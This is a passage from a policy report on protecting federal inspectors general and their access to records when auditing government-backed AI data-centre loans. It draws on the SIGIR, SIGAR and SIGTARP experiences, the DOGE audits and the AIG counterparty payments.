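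Counting reports also gives a study of one building the same weight as an audit of a whole loan programme. The Partnership acknowledges this but sees little reason to think the offices have switched to fewer, more ambitious reports. Its view is plausible, though nobody appears to have checked the reports.

The Partnership for Public Service's *Weakening the watchdogs* found that the Energy Department's inspector general, the office most relevant to AI infrastructure, lost 23 per cent of its staff in the president's first year. The administration expected the total cut from 2024 levels to exceed 25 per cent. Inspector general offices in Cabinet departments lost an average of 10 per cent of their staff that year, though budget levels did not change. An office can therefore keep its appropriation and still lose much of its capacity, so Congress would need to monitor staff numbers as well as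 budgets.

### The case for keeping inspectors general removable

Someone has to be able to remove a bad inspector general. An official with subpoena power and a secure job could pursue grudges, neglect the work or waste money, and the agencies under investigation would have little recourse. The White House defended the 2025 dismissals partly on these grounds, calling those it had removed "rogue, partisan bureaucrats". But it gave Congress no evidence about individual cases, which the notice rule is meant to require.

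SIGAR is the best example from the special offices of the risk in a "for cause" removal rule. Its first head resigned after the poor early reviews. If the head had refused to leave, such a rule might have kept a weak manager in charge of auditing a war, since poor performance can be hard to prove as neglect of duty.

The alternative to presidential removal is for inspectors general to police one another, but their record is not reassuring. CIGIE's Integrity Committee handles complaints about inspectors general and their senior staff. Four of its six members are inspectors general, and the other two come from the FBI and the Office of Government Ethics. According to GAO's *Inspectors General Integrity Committee* (2026), the committee received 16,245 complaints from fiscal year 2021 to the middle of fiscal year 2025. These led to 460 cases for review, under 3 per cent of the total, and the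 committee completed 15 investigation reports, about three a year.

A low rate could mean that most complaints were trivial or concerned someone else. But GAO also found that CIGIE frequently missed requirements when it investigated misconduct (Newhouse, 2026, *Inspector general group would be axed under new House GOP bill*), and supporters of abolishing CIGIE cite this finding. GAO itself recommended changes to the committee's reporting and other processes, which seems more proportionate than abolition. Moving complaints to the budget office would give the White House more influence over the people who audit the executive branch.

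The argument for removability is strong enough that a new watchdog should probably be removable, even if the courts would allow one that isn't. But that argument supports removal for stated reasons, with time for Congress to respond, and does not justify removal by a two-sentence email.

### What each remedy would have stopped

Four remedies come up often: multiyear funding, automatic succession by a career deputy, a fixed term for the head, and placement in the legislative branch. The table compares them against the cases in this section, assuming officials obey the law.

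| Event | Multi-year money | Career deputy takes over | Fixed term | Legislative branch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 law closing SIGIR early | No | No | No | No |
| Treasury's 2009 question about SIGTARP | No | No | No | Yes |
| Replacement of PRAC's chair, 2020 | No | Yes, if the president could name nobody else | Only if the term covered the acting post | Not if the chair still had to hold an agency post |
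| Removals in 2025 | No | No, but it would limit who took over | No, unless the courts enforced it | Yes, if the president had no removal power |
| Withholding of CIGIE's funds, 2025 | No | No | No | Yes |
| Political appointees inside offices | No | Only in the top job | No | Mostly |

Multi-year money does worst in the table, but the table leaves out its main benefit, which is keeping an office running through a funding gap. The Homeland Security Department's inspector general had three such gaps in fiscal year 2026, and one of its semiannual reports took nine months to reach the public. Money already in hand would have prevented some of that delay.

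Congress could deal with apportionment by letting the watchdog release its own money. Existing law allows this for the legislative and judicial branches and the US International Trade Commission. Adding the watchdog would be a modest change and would prevent the kind of shutdown CIGIE had in 2025.

A fixed term gives a watchdog limited protection. It gives a new president a reason to wait and makes an early removal more conspicuous, but without "for cause" protection, which *Slaughter* makes doubtful, the president can end the term at any time. Fixed terms also create regular vacancies, which would be a problem if the Senate were slow to confirm successors.

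Placing the watchdog in the legislative branch would protect it most, but would considerably limit its powers. The Supreme Court held in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that an official whom Congress can remove may not exercise executive power. A legislative watchdog would be much like GAO. It could audit deals and publish findings, but would probably have to leave criminal investigation to somebody else.

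It would also depend more on Congress. In 2025 House appropriators proposed cutting GAO's budget by almost half, although Congress did not enact the cut. Being in the legislative branch also does not by itself protect an official from removal by the president. President Trump was able to dismiss the Librarian of Congress in May 2025 because the president appoints that official.

For an office in the executive branch, succession by a career deputy is probably the most useful of the four. The law would have to bar anyone else from serving as head until the Senate confirms a successor. The head could still be removed, but there would be less to gain from it, because someone who knew the work would continue the same audit.

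Suppose a new special inspector general is due to report on the example campus's loan guarantee at month 10, and the president removes the office's head at month 8. If the deputy takes over and finishes on time, the company will have drawn $1.6 billion, and the Energy Department can still try to change the terms for the other $2.4 billion. If a new acting head shelves the audit for six months, the company will have drawn another $800 million by the time the audit comes out at month 16.

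A lawsuit would not help in time. Judge Reyes ruled eight months after the 2025 dismissals, and a ruling that took as long on this timetable would also come in month 16. Even a two-month hold on the office's money would delay the report until month 12, when the company makes its next draw.

The lead arrangement suggested earlier for a single campus allows one extra protection because two offices share the audit. The law could make the Pentagon's inspector general the lead automatically if the Energy Department's lost the post. Both offices would still need deputies who could take over, because the 2025 dismissals removed 11 of 13 Cabinet department inspectors general, including the Pentagon's. The law could also require each office to give GAO a copy of its working papers within a week of any removal, so that GAO could finish the audit if neither office did.

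## Getting records from agencies and private partners

An auditor needs the Energy Department's loan file, the Defense Department's computing contract and the company's accounts to find out how much the example campus relies on Defense Department purchases to repay its guaranteed loans. By law, the two departments must give their records to their inspectors general, but an inspector general can do little except complain if the department refuses. A company usually doesn't have to give an inspector general anything until it receives a subpoena, but a court can enforce the subpoena.

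### What agencies owe

Under the U.S. Code, inspectors general have "timely access" to all records available to their own agencies that relate to the programmes they oversee. Other laws limit this right only if they expressly mention the inspector general. (Grand jury material is an exception, and the Attorney General decides on each request for it.)

An inspector general has a weaker right to other agencies' records. It can ask any federal agency for information, but the agency has to provide it only "insofar as is practicable" and only if the agency's own regulations don't forbid it. The Energy Department's inspector general could therefore insist on seeing the loan file but might not get the Defense Department's contract. A lead arrangement avoids this problem because each office has full access to its own department's records. A special inspector general would need a statute granting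 the stronger right at every agency that supports a project.

Inspectors general cannot subpoena federal agencies. When an agency unreasonably refuses a request, an ordinary inspector general must report the refusal to the head of their own agency, which doesn't help much if the head ordered the refusal. The inspector general could then send Congress a seven-day letter about a flagrant problem. SIGPR could go to Congress more directly because it had to report any refusal it considered unreasonable "without delay," according to the Congressional Research Service's *Special Inspector General for Pandemic Recovery*. But reporting a refusal doesn't produce the records unless someone in Congress issues a subpoena or holds up something the agency wants.

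### The refusals to SIGAR

SIGAR had worked with the State Department and USAID for more than a decade when their cooperation broke down after the 2021 withdrawal from Afghanistan. In April 2022 SIGAR sent State a draft interim report based on Defense Department information, other sources and material from past years. State replied the next day that it would not comment, according to a SIGAR timeline.

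In a formal notification to Congress on 22 June, SIGAR (2022) accused State and USAID officials of choosing to "violate the law" and obstruct its work. The notification did not help, as both agencies had assisted with the July quarterly report but largely declined to answer questions for the October one, according to a SIGAR email reported by Government Executive (2022).

In its October report, SIGAR told Congress that, for the first time in its history, it could not fully account for US spending in Afghanistan. USAID and the Treasury had refused to cooperate at all, and State had supplied high-level funding figures but no programme details. The House Foreign Affairs Committee (2022) quoted these findings in a letter of protest that December, almost six months after SIGAR's notification.

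A State spokesperson told Politico that SIGAR's mandate covered only money for "reconstruction" and not the continuing aid, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative outlet. The spokesperson also said the two agencies had answered dozens of questions in writing and supplied thousands of pages. Those pages may still have omitted records the auditors needed, and State's reading of the mandate looks fairly weak, because SIGAR's statute also covered goods and services for the Afghan people. But the argument let State present its refusal as a disagreement about jurisdiction, so the model clause in the section on jurisdiction requires agencies to keep supplying records during such disagreements.

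A delay like SIGAR's would be expensive at the example campus. If the Energy Department began withholding its loan file in month 4 and Congress was still writing letters about it in month 10, the company would have drawn another $800 million in those six months.

### The signing statement on SIGPR

President Trump objected to SIGPR's duty to report refusals on the day he signed it into law, 27 March 2020. In the White House's *Statement by the President*, he wrote that his administration would not treat the provision as allowing reports to Congress "without the presidential supervision" that the Constitution requires. He cited the clause that requires the president to ensure the laws are faithfully executed.

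A signing statement does not repeal anything, as an expert quoted in PubKGroup's *Trump objects to pandemic spending oversight* pointed out. It could still make the head of an oversight office hesitate, because the president who signed it can also remove that person. It is hard to tell whether this statement did, because SIGPR's main dispute over records, about the Treasury's relief programmes, took place mostly after Trump left office.

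The constitutional argument may look stronger after *Trump v. Slaughter*. Drafters could make reporting more routine, for example by having each quarterly report list every records request more than 30 days overdue, with the agency's written reason. A president could object to this too, but suppressing a standard table would be more noticeable than discouraging one letter.

### GAO's audit of DOGE

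The most recent large test of access to agency records was GAO's examination, from March 2025 to September 2026, of how six agencies handled the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the administration's cost-cutting team. GAO tried to establish which computer systems the team's members could use and whether they followed the agencies' security rules (*DOGE*, 2026).

Four agencies reported that DOGE teams had access to more than 23 systems, some with sensitive personal information. None of the four provided enough information to show what team members could do in those systems, such as whether they could change data. The Small Business Administration and the Department of Veterans Affairs did not answer the question. Only three agencies provided documents on security controls.

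Some of the gaps involved a single team member. According to GAO's *DOGE* summary page, the Education Department supplied signed security rules for five of its six team members and ignored repeated requests for the sixth. The Securities and Exchange Commission showed that one member had undergone a background check in 2017 but would not confirm that the member had passed.

Agencies gave different reasons for withholding records from GAO's audit of DOGE's data practices. *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE’s data practices* (Bracken, 2026) reports that three cited pending litigation or the nature of the information. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau also complained of an "undue burden". The general counsel of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) argued that GAO could not conduct an audit at the request of a committee's ranking member, usually the senior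 member of the minority party. *Agencies withheld records needed to verify DOGE data safeguards, GAO says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) counts NOAA as one of two agencies that challenged GAO's authority to investigate.

GAO replied that it had ample authority, had routinely obtained the same kind of information in earlier security audits, and had kept it as confidential as the agencies are required to. Its legal argument is persuasive, but it did not get GAO the records.

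Access to records can clear an agency as well as embarrass it, as GAO's two earlier DOGE audits, both published in April 2026, show. At the Treasury's payments bureau, GAO found that a DOGE team member had failed to secure information properly because controls were incomplete. At the National Labor Relations Board, it found no evidence that the DOGE team had used the systems it requested.

The refusals went beyond these six agencies. The Executive Office of the President did not respond when GAO asked for DOGE staff's training records and financial disclosures. The Washington Post saw emails in which a lawyer for the Department of Health and Human Services wanted to "close out the engagement". NOTUS's *The Trump Administration Keeps Ghosting Its Congressional Watchdog* describes a GAO study whose analysts had to rely on court filings, official notices and press releases. DOGE was unusually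 contentious, and agencies might be more forthcoming about a loan guarantee, but an AI campus that the White House had promoted could easily become contentious as well.

### Subpoenas to companies

Inspectors general can subpoena documents, data and physical objects from private parties without asking a court first. In a report to Congress from about 2002, the U.S. Department of Justice counted roughly 335 subpoena powers across the executive branch and said that those held by inspectors general were the most commonly used.

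If a company refuses to comply, enforcement usually goes like this:

1. The inspector general asks a US attorney's office, which is part of the Justice Department, to go to court. The office checks the subpoena and can decline.
2. The court orders the company to explain why it should not have to comply.
3. The judge decides whether the inquiry has a legitimate purpose, whether the records are relevant to it, whether the government already has them, and whether the inspector general followed the required steps.
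4. If the judge orders the company to comply, it can appeal immediately. Penalties for contempt normally come only if it disobeys the order.

The legal test strongly favours the government. The inspector general does not need probable cause to suspect a crime, and a company that alleges bad faith has to show that the institution acted in bad faith, not just one official. The Justice Department could be a bigger obstacle, because an administration that wanted to protect a company could have the department's lawyers decline the case.

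Contested subpoenas take a long time to resolve. The Pentagon's inspector general issued a subpoena to the company ISS Marine on 28 March 2011, and Judge Howell ruled on it in November 2012, about 20 months later. In *United States of America v. Capitol Supply Inc* (Howell, 2014), which concerned subpoenas from the General Services Administration's inspector general, the government went to court in 2013 and got a ruling in March 2014.

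An appeal adds more time. *Burlington Northern Railroad Co. v. Office of Inspector General* (King, 1993) describes a case in which a district court had refused to enforce a subpoena to a railway. The appeal has a 1991 case number and the appeals court ruled in February 1993, so the appeal alone took more than a year.

These cases are a biased sample, because companies that comply never appear in court reports. Most subpoenas probably take much less time. But a company with something to hide has the most reason to fight, and in the campus example it would gain a lot from delay. If a watchdog issued a subpoena at month 4 and the dispute took 20 months, the ruling would come at month 24, when the company makes its last draw.

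### Compelling people to talk

The special inspectors general got their subpoena power from the Inspector General Act, and it covered documents but not testimony. They could put a willing witness under oath but could not make anyone appear. When the Energy Department's inspector general tried to subpoena testimony, a district court refused to enforce the subpoena, and an appeals court confirmed in 1979 that inspectors general lacked this power.

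Congress has made a few exceptions. The Congressional Research Service's *Testimonial Subpoena Authority and Inspectors General* (2023) lists three:

| Office | Limits on compelling testimony |
|---|---|
| Defense Department's inspector general | Must notify the Attorney General seven days before |
| Veterans Affairs' inspector general | Ten days' notice; the Attorney General could object; authority due to end in May 2025 |
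| PRAC | No specific limits or notice |

Current federal employees must answer an inspector general's questions even without a subpoena, but they can avoid them by resigning. In AI infrastructure, an official who negotiated a loan guarantee could plausibly go to work for the borrower. The Energy Department's inspector general could then ask for an interview but not compel one. The Pentagon's inspector general could compel testimony within its own jurisdiction, which is another advantage of a joint audit.

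The main objection is that an inspector general could abuse subpoena power. A bill that passed the House but did not become law would have required a panel of inspectors general to approve each subpoena. In its first few months with the power, the Veterans Affairs office used it only twice. This suggests restraint, but also that the power may not be needed often. Requiring a new AI watchdog to notify the Attorney General and get a panel's approval would be a reasonable compromise, as long as the panel had to decide within a week or so.

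### SIGTARP's letters to the banks

SIGTARP made its best-known request for private records by letter. The Treasury had put nearly $200 billion into banks through the Capital Purchase Program, the largest part of the bank rescue, without requiring them to report how they used the money. SIGTARP recommended requiring such reports, but the Treasury declined, with limited exceptions.

On 5 February 2009, SIGTARP wrote to all 364 institutions that had completed funding agreements by the end of January. It asked whether they kept the rescue money separate, what they had done with it, what they planned to do with the rest, and what they could not have done without it. It also asked for supporting documents, including internal emails and budgets, and for a signed statement that the answers were accurate. The questions were open-ended because the recipients ranged from small local banks to eight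 institutions that had received 73 per cent of the money.

All 364 recipients replied. SIGTARP (2009) published its analysis on 20 July, five and a half months after sending the letters. The analysis covered the 360 recipients in the Capital Purchase Program and left the other four, including General Motors and the insurer AIG, for a later report.

| Reported use of the money | Banks | Share of 360 |
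|---|---|---|
| Lending | 300 | 83 per cent |
| Capital cushion and other reserves | 156 | 43 per cent |
| Investments | 110 | 31 per cent |
| Repaying debt | 52 | 14 per cent |
| Buying other banks or their assets | 15 | 4 per cent |

The shares add up to more than 100 per cent because many banks reported several uses. Only 44 banks had kept the money separate, but the others' answers were about as informative.

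The Treasury still objected that money is interchangeable, so a bank that reported a loan "from" rescue funds might have made the same loan anyway. This is a good argument against treating the survey as a measure of the programme's effect. SIGTARP replied that a family with one bank account can still explain what it did with a large bonus, and that an auditor could check many of the answers, such as a bank's claim to have repaid a particular loan.

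SIGTARP did not verify the banks' statements, most of which gave no figure for new lending, and it warned that the data would not support statistical conclusions. The survey is better evidence that companies can account for public money, and that a watchdog can get them to do so quickly, than of what the rescue achieved. The banks also had reasons to cooperate that a data centre developer might not have. They were closely regulated, and many must have worried about public anger.

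### Why AI partnerships are harder

Four features of AI infrastructure make it easier to refuse a request or to answer it incompletely.

Trade secrets are the most obvious reason for a company to withhold records, but they are a weaker legal defence than companies may suggest. The Trade Secrets Act restricts what federal employees can disclose but does not limit what they can request. A company's wish to keep its chip prices from competitors usually justifies handling the records carefully, not withholding them, and a court can attach safeguards to an order to produce them.

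Classified work is a more serious obstacle. If the Defense Department uses part of the campus for secret projects, the usage logs may also be secret, and an auditor without a clearance could not check whether the department received the computing it paid for. One solution is to keep two sets of logs. The open set would show the total capacity delivered to each customer by month, and the classified set would show what the Defense Department ran. Auditors could answer most questions about the loan guarantee using only the open set.

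Developers also commonly divide a project among several companies. One might hold the lease, another the buildings and a third the chips. Suppose the example campus fails at month 20, owing $3.2 billion, and the Energy Department expects to recover 70 per cent, or $2.24 billion. If that figure includes $800 million for chips that belong to a sister company, the recovery falls to $1.44 billion and the public's loss rises from $960 million to $1.76 billion. The borrower's accounts might not show that the sister company owns the chips. An inspector general can subpoena the sister company, but a subpoena is harder to enforce against a parent company abroad.

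An agency may buy computing as an ordinary commercial service, on the supplier's standard terms and with no right to audit. If the Defense Department did this, it would receive invoices but might have no contractual way to check them against the machines' records. Its inspector general could subpoena those records, but only if the supplier had kept them.

### Putting the right in the award

The government can get records faster if the company has already agreed to provide them in the loan guarantee, lease or purchase contract. A company that resists a subpoena keeps its money while the government goes to court. If the contract makes further money conditional on the records, a company that withholds them has to go to court or do without that money until the dispute ends.

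Congress has used similar leverage elsewhere. The Justice Department's report describes how the Federal Maritime Commission could suspend a shipping company's tariff if the company failed to supply information, then fine the company up to $50,000 for each shipment it carried under the suspended tariff.

For the example campus, the clause might work like this:

- The company, its parent and every affiliate that owns project assets sign the clause, and they require their main contractors to accept it too.
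- The Energy and Defense departments, their inspectors general and GAO can each request records, inspect the site and interview staff.
- The company has 30 days to answer. If it misses the deadline, the Energy Department holds back 10 per cent of the next draw. If the records are still missing at the following draw, it holds back the whole of that draw.
- Only the Secretary of Energy can waive a holdback, in writing, with a copy to the inspector general and Congress.

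If an auditor requested records at month 4, they would be due at month 5. A company that ignored the request would lose $80 million of its draw at month 6 and the full $800 million at month 12. Starting with the smaller amount makes the threat more believable, because few officials would stop a flagship project over one missing file. The holdback should not affect the guarantee on money already lent, or lenders would charge more for the risk.

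This leverage ends with the last draw at month 24. The Defense Department's payments of about $25 million a month could replace it for the remaining years of that contract. After that, the loan agreement would need some other penalty, such as a higher guarantee fee.

Congress should require the clause by statute. Otherwise, an agency eager to close a deal could bargain it away, much as the Commerce Department dropped the claw-back conditions on Intel's earlier grant. The clause only supplements the subpoena, which can still reach banks, suppliers and former partners that never agreed to the clause.

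### Which records, and who keeps them

SIGTARP had to ask banks to preserve documents months after they had received the money. An award can require this from the start.

| Record | What an auditor can check | Who keeps it | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw requests, with invoices and proof of payment | Whether each $800 million went into the campus | Company, with copies to the Energy Department | Six years after the loans are repaid |
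| Chip inventory: model, serial number, price, location, owner and any lender's claim | Whether the collateral exists and belongs to the borrower | Whichever company owns the chips, updated quarterly | Same |
| Power and usage logs | Whether the machines run, and whether the Defense Department gets what it pays for | Site operator; the Defense Department for classified logs | Hourly data for three years, monthly totals as above |
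| Ownership records and side agreements | Payments to related companies, and promises that shift risk to the public | Company, parent and affiliates | Six years after the loans are repaid |
| Valuations and financial models, with their assumptions | Whether the 5 per cent loss estimate was reasonable, and what the land and warrants are worth | Energy Department and company | Same, or six years after the lease ends for the land |

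The periods are judgement calls. They need to outlast the loans because a false invoice from month 6 might go unnoticed until the company misses a payment years later. A shorter period seems reasonable for hourly logs, which would be bulky. The company should also send copies of the main records to the Energy Department or an independent custodian every quarter, since it may stop paying for the servers that hold the originals if it goes bankrupt.

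The records are much more useful together than separately. Suppose a draw request includes $600 million for 15,000 chips at $40,000 each, but the inventory lists only 12,000. That leaves $120 million for the auditor to ask about. If each chip, with its cooling and other equipment, uses 1.5 kilowatts, 15,000 of them should draw 22.5 megawatts at full power. A reading of 18 megawatts would fit 12,000 chips at full power, but also 15,000 chips that were idle a fifth of the time. The power log cannot establish how many chips there are, but it would justify a visit to count them.

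### The companies' case for confidentiality

Developers have good reasons to worry about handing over these records. A competitor who knew a campus's power price and chip orders could estimate its costs and undercut it. Detailed site plans could help an attacker. Customers may have insisted on secrecy in their contracts, and an auditor may later take a job with a rival. If the demands seemed too risky, some companies might stay out of federal programmes or ask for better terms.

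The law already addresses part of this concern. Federal employees who disclose trade secrets without authority can lose their jobs and go to prison for up to a year. The Freedom of Information Act lets agencies withhold confidential commercial information from the public, and the Inspector General Act does not authorize inspectors general to publish information that other laws protect.

The watchdog can better protect companies' confidential information by limiting what it collects. It needs to know how much computing capacity each customer bought, but not what the customers ran on it or the contents of their AI models. Auditors could read the most sensitive contracts in a secure room without taking copies. A company could mark what it considers secret and get notice before any release, with perhaps ten days to object.

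Publication is more difficult. Many banks asked SIGTARP to keep their answers confidential, so its report quoted them without names. It later posted the individual responses, with redactions, on its page *Use Of Funds Survey Responses*. A bank could stay anonymous among 360 banks, but a report on one 10-gigawatt campus, or on the example campus, would identify the company however carefully the auditors worded it.

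In audits of government contractors, inspectors general must already note each redaction in the public version of their significant findings and give the full version to congressional committees within seven days. A report on the example campus could do the same, telling the public that the chips were worth less than the Energy Department had assumed but showing the prices only to the committees. The terms of the public support, such as the rent, the guarantee fee and the warrant price, should be public from the start, even if they are commercially sensitive, because the government agreed to them on the public's behalf.

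## Reviewing deals before and while the money moves

A watchdog's findings are most useful while an agency can still change a deal or withhold a payment. The special inspectors general mostly arrived too late for that. By the time they published their first audits, agencies had signed many of the largest deals and paid out a lot of the money.

### How late the offices were

| Office | Money began to move | Head took office | First audit | Gap between money and audit |
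|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIGIR | Spring 2003 | 20 January 2004 | Mid-2004 | More than a year |
| SIGAR | 2002 | July 2008 | 2009 | About seven years |
| SIGTARP | October 2008 | 15 December 2008 | 20 July 2009 | About nine months |
| SIGPR | July 2020, for the loans it oversaw | June 2020 | 2021 at the earliest | Six months or more |

SIGTARP was quicker, perhaps partly because SIGIR informally lent it staff, but the bank rescue moved faster still. According to SIGTARP's *Quarterly Report to Congress* (2009), the Treasury had spent $328.6 billion by 31 March 2009, or 47 per cent of what Congress had authorised, while the office's first six audits were still under way. SIGPR had a head before the first loans it was to oversee went out, but almost no staff.

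The worst shortage in Iraq was of investigators. SIGIR's *Iraq Reconstruction Lessons Learned from Investigations, 2004−2012* (2012) reports that more than $42 billion became available to the occupation government in the year after May 2003, and much of the spending was in cash. In its last six weeks, that government transferred or committed more than $5 billion of Iraqi money. At the time, the Pentagon's criminal investigators had three people rotating in and out of the country, and USAID's inspector general had one.

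The new office had opened 69 cases by the end of June 2004. It then began to lose staff because the law required it to close that December, and it had to recruit again when Congress postponed the closure in October. It had 19 investigators by autumn 2007, more than four years after the spending began.

Thin oversight allowed a fraud in the town of Hilla. Robert Stein, who controlled the occupation government's cash there, steered more than $8 million to companies owned by Philip Bloom in return for bribes. Contracts above $500,000 needed approval from Baghdad, so Stein split the work. Bloom got ten contracts for one police academy, each worth slightly more than $480,000.

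After an Air Force sergeant tipped off the auditors in April 2004, they found that Stein had not signed for a $30 million cash withdrawal. By then the money was gone, and the academy had collapsing roofs and classrooms that smelled of sewage. Anyone who added up the contracts by project could have spotted the scheme earlier.

In another case, the investigators found in time that an adviser had manipulated the award of a $7.2 million security contract and authorised a $2.3 million advance. The occupation government cancelled the contract, and the contractor repaid the advance. SIGIR had an interest in concluding that early oversight works, and we can't know how much crime a larger team would have deterred. But recovering an advance is easier than recovering the price of a finished building.

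SIGAR started late and then performed badly. Inspectors general periodically review one another's work, and the 2010 reviews of SIGAR criticized both its audits and its investigations. SIGIR had recently passed its own review with no deficiencies. Senators from both parties called for the removal of SIGAR's head, the retired Marine general Arnold Fields, and he left in February 2011. Two acting heads followed before John Sopko took over in July 2012.

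SIGAR therefore spent about 17 months without a permanent head, during some of the most expensive years of Afghan reconstruction. It recovered well, but no later audit could change how agencies had already spent the money. A new AI office would have the same problem if it opened with a weak team, and data centre loans can go out faster than a new head can replace poor managers.

Cancelling deals late can also save little money. By July 2025, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had cancelled 344 contracts in a government-wide drive to cut spending. TIGTA (2026), the inspector general for the tax agency, found that the savings were limited or unknown, because the IRS had already spent most of the money or the contracts had no money committed to them.

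### Faster ways to work

A full audit typically takes months. An office can act sooner by commenting on draft terms, sending short alert letters, tracking money every quarter and checking individual payments.

Terms are easiest to change while they are still in draft. In 2009 the Treasury planned to pay mortgage companies $1,000 for each loan they modified to help a struggling homeowner. SIGTARP warned that a corrupt company could push through modifications that were bound to fail and keep the fee. It recommended paying only after verifying that the homeowner had made several payments. The Treasury added a trial period of three payments but did not require independent proof of them, so a company could still lie about whether they had been made. SIGTARP's warning was a partial success, and it cost much less than investigating thousands of false claims would have.

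Auditors send an official an alert letter when a problem cannot wait for the full audit. SIGAR issued them throughout its existence. The letters rest on less evidence than an audit, so auditors have to separate what they have confirmed from what they only suspect. A false alarm could hold up a sound project and make officials less likely to heed the next letter.

SIGIR also used less formal methods. *Testimony of Stuart W. Bowen, Jr* (Bowen, 2010) describes weekly updates that let the managers of the Iraq programme fix problems before an audit was finished. SIGIR's staff also sat in on many of the managers' day-to-day meetings. PRAC's data analysis came too late to stop many pandemic payments. It has since worked with CIGIE on a guide for other offices that collects experts' advice on faster oversight.

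Quarterly tracking is useful only if the figures are recent. SIGIR gathered data from all the agencies involved within weeks of publishing each report. For a data centre, it would probably be most useful to compare the public and private money spent so far, because a developer short of private funds has a strong reason to draw the public money first.

Checks at each payment need someone to enforce them. TIGTA (2025) found that the IRS made 69 payments, worth about $49.4 million, even though none of the files contained the required report confirming the quality of the work. The auditors chose these payments by judgement, so the result is not an agency-wide rate, and a missing report does not prove that the work was bad. A system that blocked payment until the report was filed would be harder to ignore than the requirement alone.

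A recent IRS purchase shows what a review before signing might catch. As part of the same drive to cut costs, the agency hurriedly bought a platform to track its contract spending. The vendor charged an introductory $500,000 for the first six months, then $4.5 million for the next 12, or 4.5 times as much per month. TIGTA found that the IRS had not done enough market research before agreeing to the higher price, and that the contract lacked clear milestones for the vendor's engineering work, according to Bracken (2026) in *Watchdog*.

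The IRS disagreed about the research, saying it had awarded the underlying agreement competitively. That is a reasonable defence of the first price but a weaker defence of such a large increase. Two days after receiving TIGTA's draft report in September 2026, the IRS said it would shut the platform down. The draft may have prompted the decision, though the timing doesn't prove it. Either way, questioning the price would have been more useful before the IRS signed the third contract.

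### Conflicts of interest in the Public-Private Investment Program

SIGTARP's best-documented attempt to influence a deal in advance was over the Public-Private Investment Program. The Treasury announced the details in March 2009. Private managers would run funds using public and private money to buy mortgage securities, which banks were struggling to sell. SIGTARP published its objections in April, before any fund had received money.

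SIGTARP's main concern was that a manager might already own the securities the fund was buying. In its example, a manager owns 1 million bonds worth $20 each and uses the public fund to buy enough of the same bonds to push the price to $30. The manager gains $10 million on its own holding, even if the fund overpaid.

SIGTARP recommended strict conflict-of-interest rules, disclosure of the funds' owners and trades, and screening of investors to prevent money laundering. It also wanted managers to keep every record, including instant messages, according to the law firm Akin Gump's summary, *SIGTARP Makes New Recommendations Regarding PPIP*. SIGTARP warned that if the funds could borrow again through a Federal Reserve lending programme, private investors would have less of their own money at stake and less reason to check what they bought.

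Congress intervened in May. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 12—Banks and Banking*, the government had to consult SIGTARP on the conflict rules, and managers had to put those rules into effect before their funds received federal money. The Treasury could still reject SIGTARP's advice. Congress also gave SIGTARP another $15 million.

The Treasury adopted much of what SIGTARP wanted. Treasury's *Summary of Conflicts of Interest Rules and Ethical Guidelines* lists the main requirements:

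- A fund could not trade these securities with its manager's affiliates, with another manager's fund in the programme, or with an investor that had supplied 10 per cent or more of its private capital.
- Each manager had to put at least $20 million of its own money into the fund.
- Managers had to report their holdings of eligible securities across all their funds, public and private.
- The Treasury and SIGTARP could audit compliance every year, or at any other time.

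The Treasury refused to require a wall between the people running a public fund and the rest of the manager's business. Three of the nine managers already had similar walls for other government programmes, according to a SIGTARP passage quoted in POGO's *New Reports and Testimony from TARP Watchdog*. The Treasury said it wanted rules that protected taxpayers but still attracted private capital and expertise. A wall would presumably have made it harder for a firm to assign its best traders to the public fund.

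The consequences appeared within weeks of the first trades. In late October 2009, a portfolio manager who ran both a public fund and a private one sold a security from the private fund to a dealer just after a rating agency had downgraded it. Minutes later, the manager bought it from the dealer for the public fund at a slightly higher price. The ban on trading with affiliates did not prevent this because the trades went through a dealer.

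Treasury officials told SIGTARP about the trades. SIGTARP's *Quarterly Report to Congress* (2010) called the problem a direct result of the refusal to require walls. SIGTARP was still reviewing the trades, and they may have had an innocent explanation. But a wall would have kept one person from managing both funds, and SIGTARP had asked for one before the money moved.

Its advice also came before the funds had invested most of their money. Orrick's *Treasury Releases PPIP Report* shows that they had invested about $4.3 billion of their $24.8 billion in purchasing power, or 17 per cent, by the end of 2009. The Treasury could still tighten the rules for the rest, and it later agreed to make managers disclose derivatives trades, according to POGO's *SIGTARP Reports That Bailout Accomplishments Came at a Great Cost*. It also closed one fund without losing any money in January 2010, after key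 staff left the manager.

### Paying AIG's counterparties in full

SIGTARP's audit of the payments to AIG's trading partners came a year after the decision to make them. AIG, a large insurer, had sold other financial firms (its "counterparties") contracts that worked like insurance on mortgage securities. As the securities lost value, AIG had to give these firms more and more cash as collateral. By September 2008 it was about to run out of cash.

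The Federal Reserve Bank of New York had expected private lenders to rescue AIG and had no other plan. When they backed out, it lent AIG $85 billion on 16 September and largely copied the terms of the failed private deal, including an effective interest rate above 11 per cent. Barofsky (2010), in *Statement of Neil Barofsky*, told a House committee that the New York Fed had given the terms almost no independent thought. Within days, New York Fed officials realised that the interest alone made another downgrade of AIG's credit rating much more likely, and they thought a downgrade would be devastating.

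In November, the New York Fed set up a company, Maiden Lane III, to buy the securities from the counterparties and cancel AIG's contracts. Over two days, New York Fed officials phoned eight of the largest counterparties to ask for a discount. The Swiss bank UBS offered 2 per cent if the others did the same, but they refused, and the New York Fed paid all the counterparties in full.

The counterparties received about $27.1 billion for the securities and kept $35 billion of collateral. This total of $62.1 billion went to 16 firms, according to ABC News' *Watchdog* (2009). If all 16 had accepted UBS's 2 per cent reduction, the saving would have been about $1.2 billion.

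The New York Fed's officials gave SIGTARP several reasons for not pressing harder:

- They wanted to treat all the counterparties alike.
- They did not want to use their power as a regulator while acting for AIG.
- The contracts entitled the counterparties to full payment.
- They thought it wrong to threaten a bankruptcy they had no plan to carry out.
- They feared that rating agencies would doubt the government's support for AIG.

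Barofsky accepted that these were valid concerns but argued that together they left almost no chance of a discount. Equal treatment, for example, let any large counterparty block concessions from all the others. The New York Fed had also understood that the French regulator would not let two French banks accept less. The regulator later told SIGTARP that it had been open to high-level talks, although it thought a discount would need an exception to French law and probably everyone's agreement.

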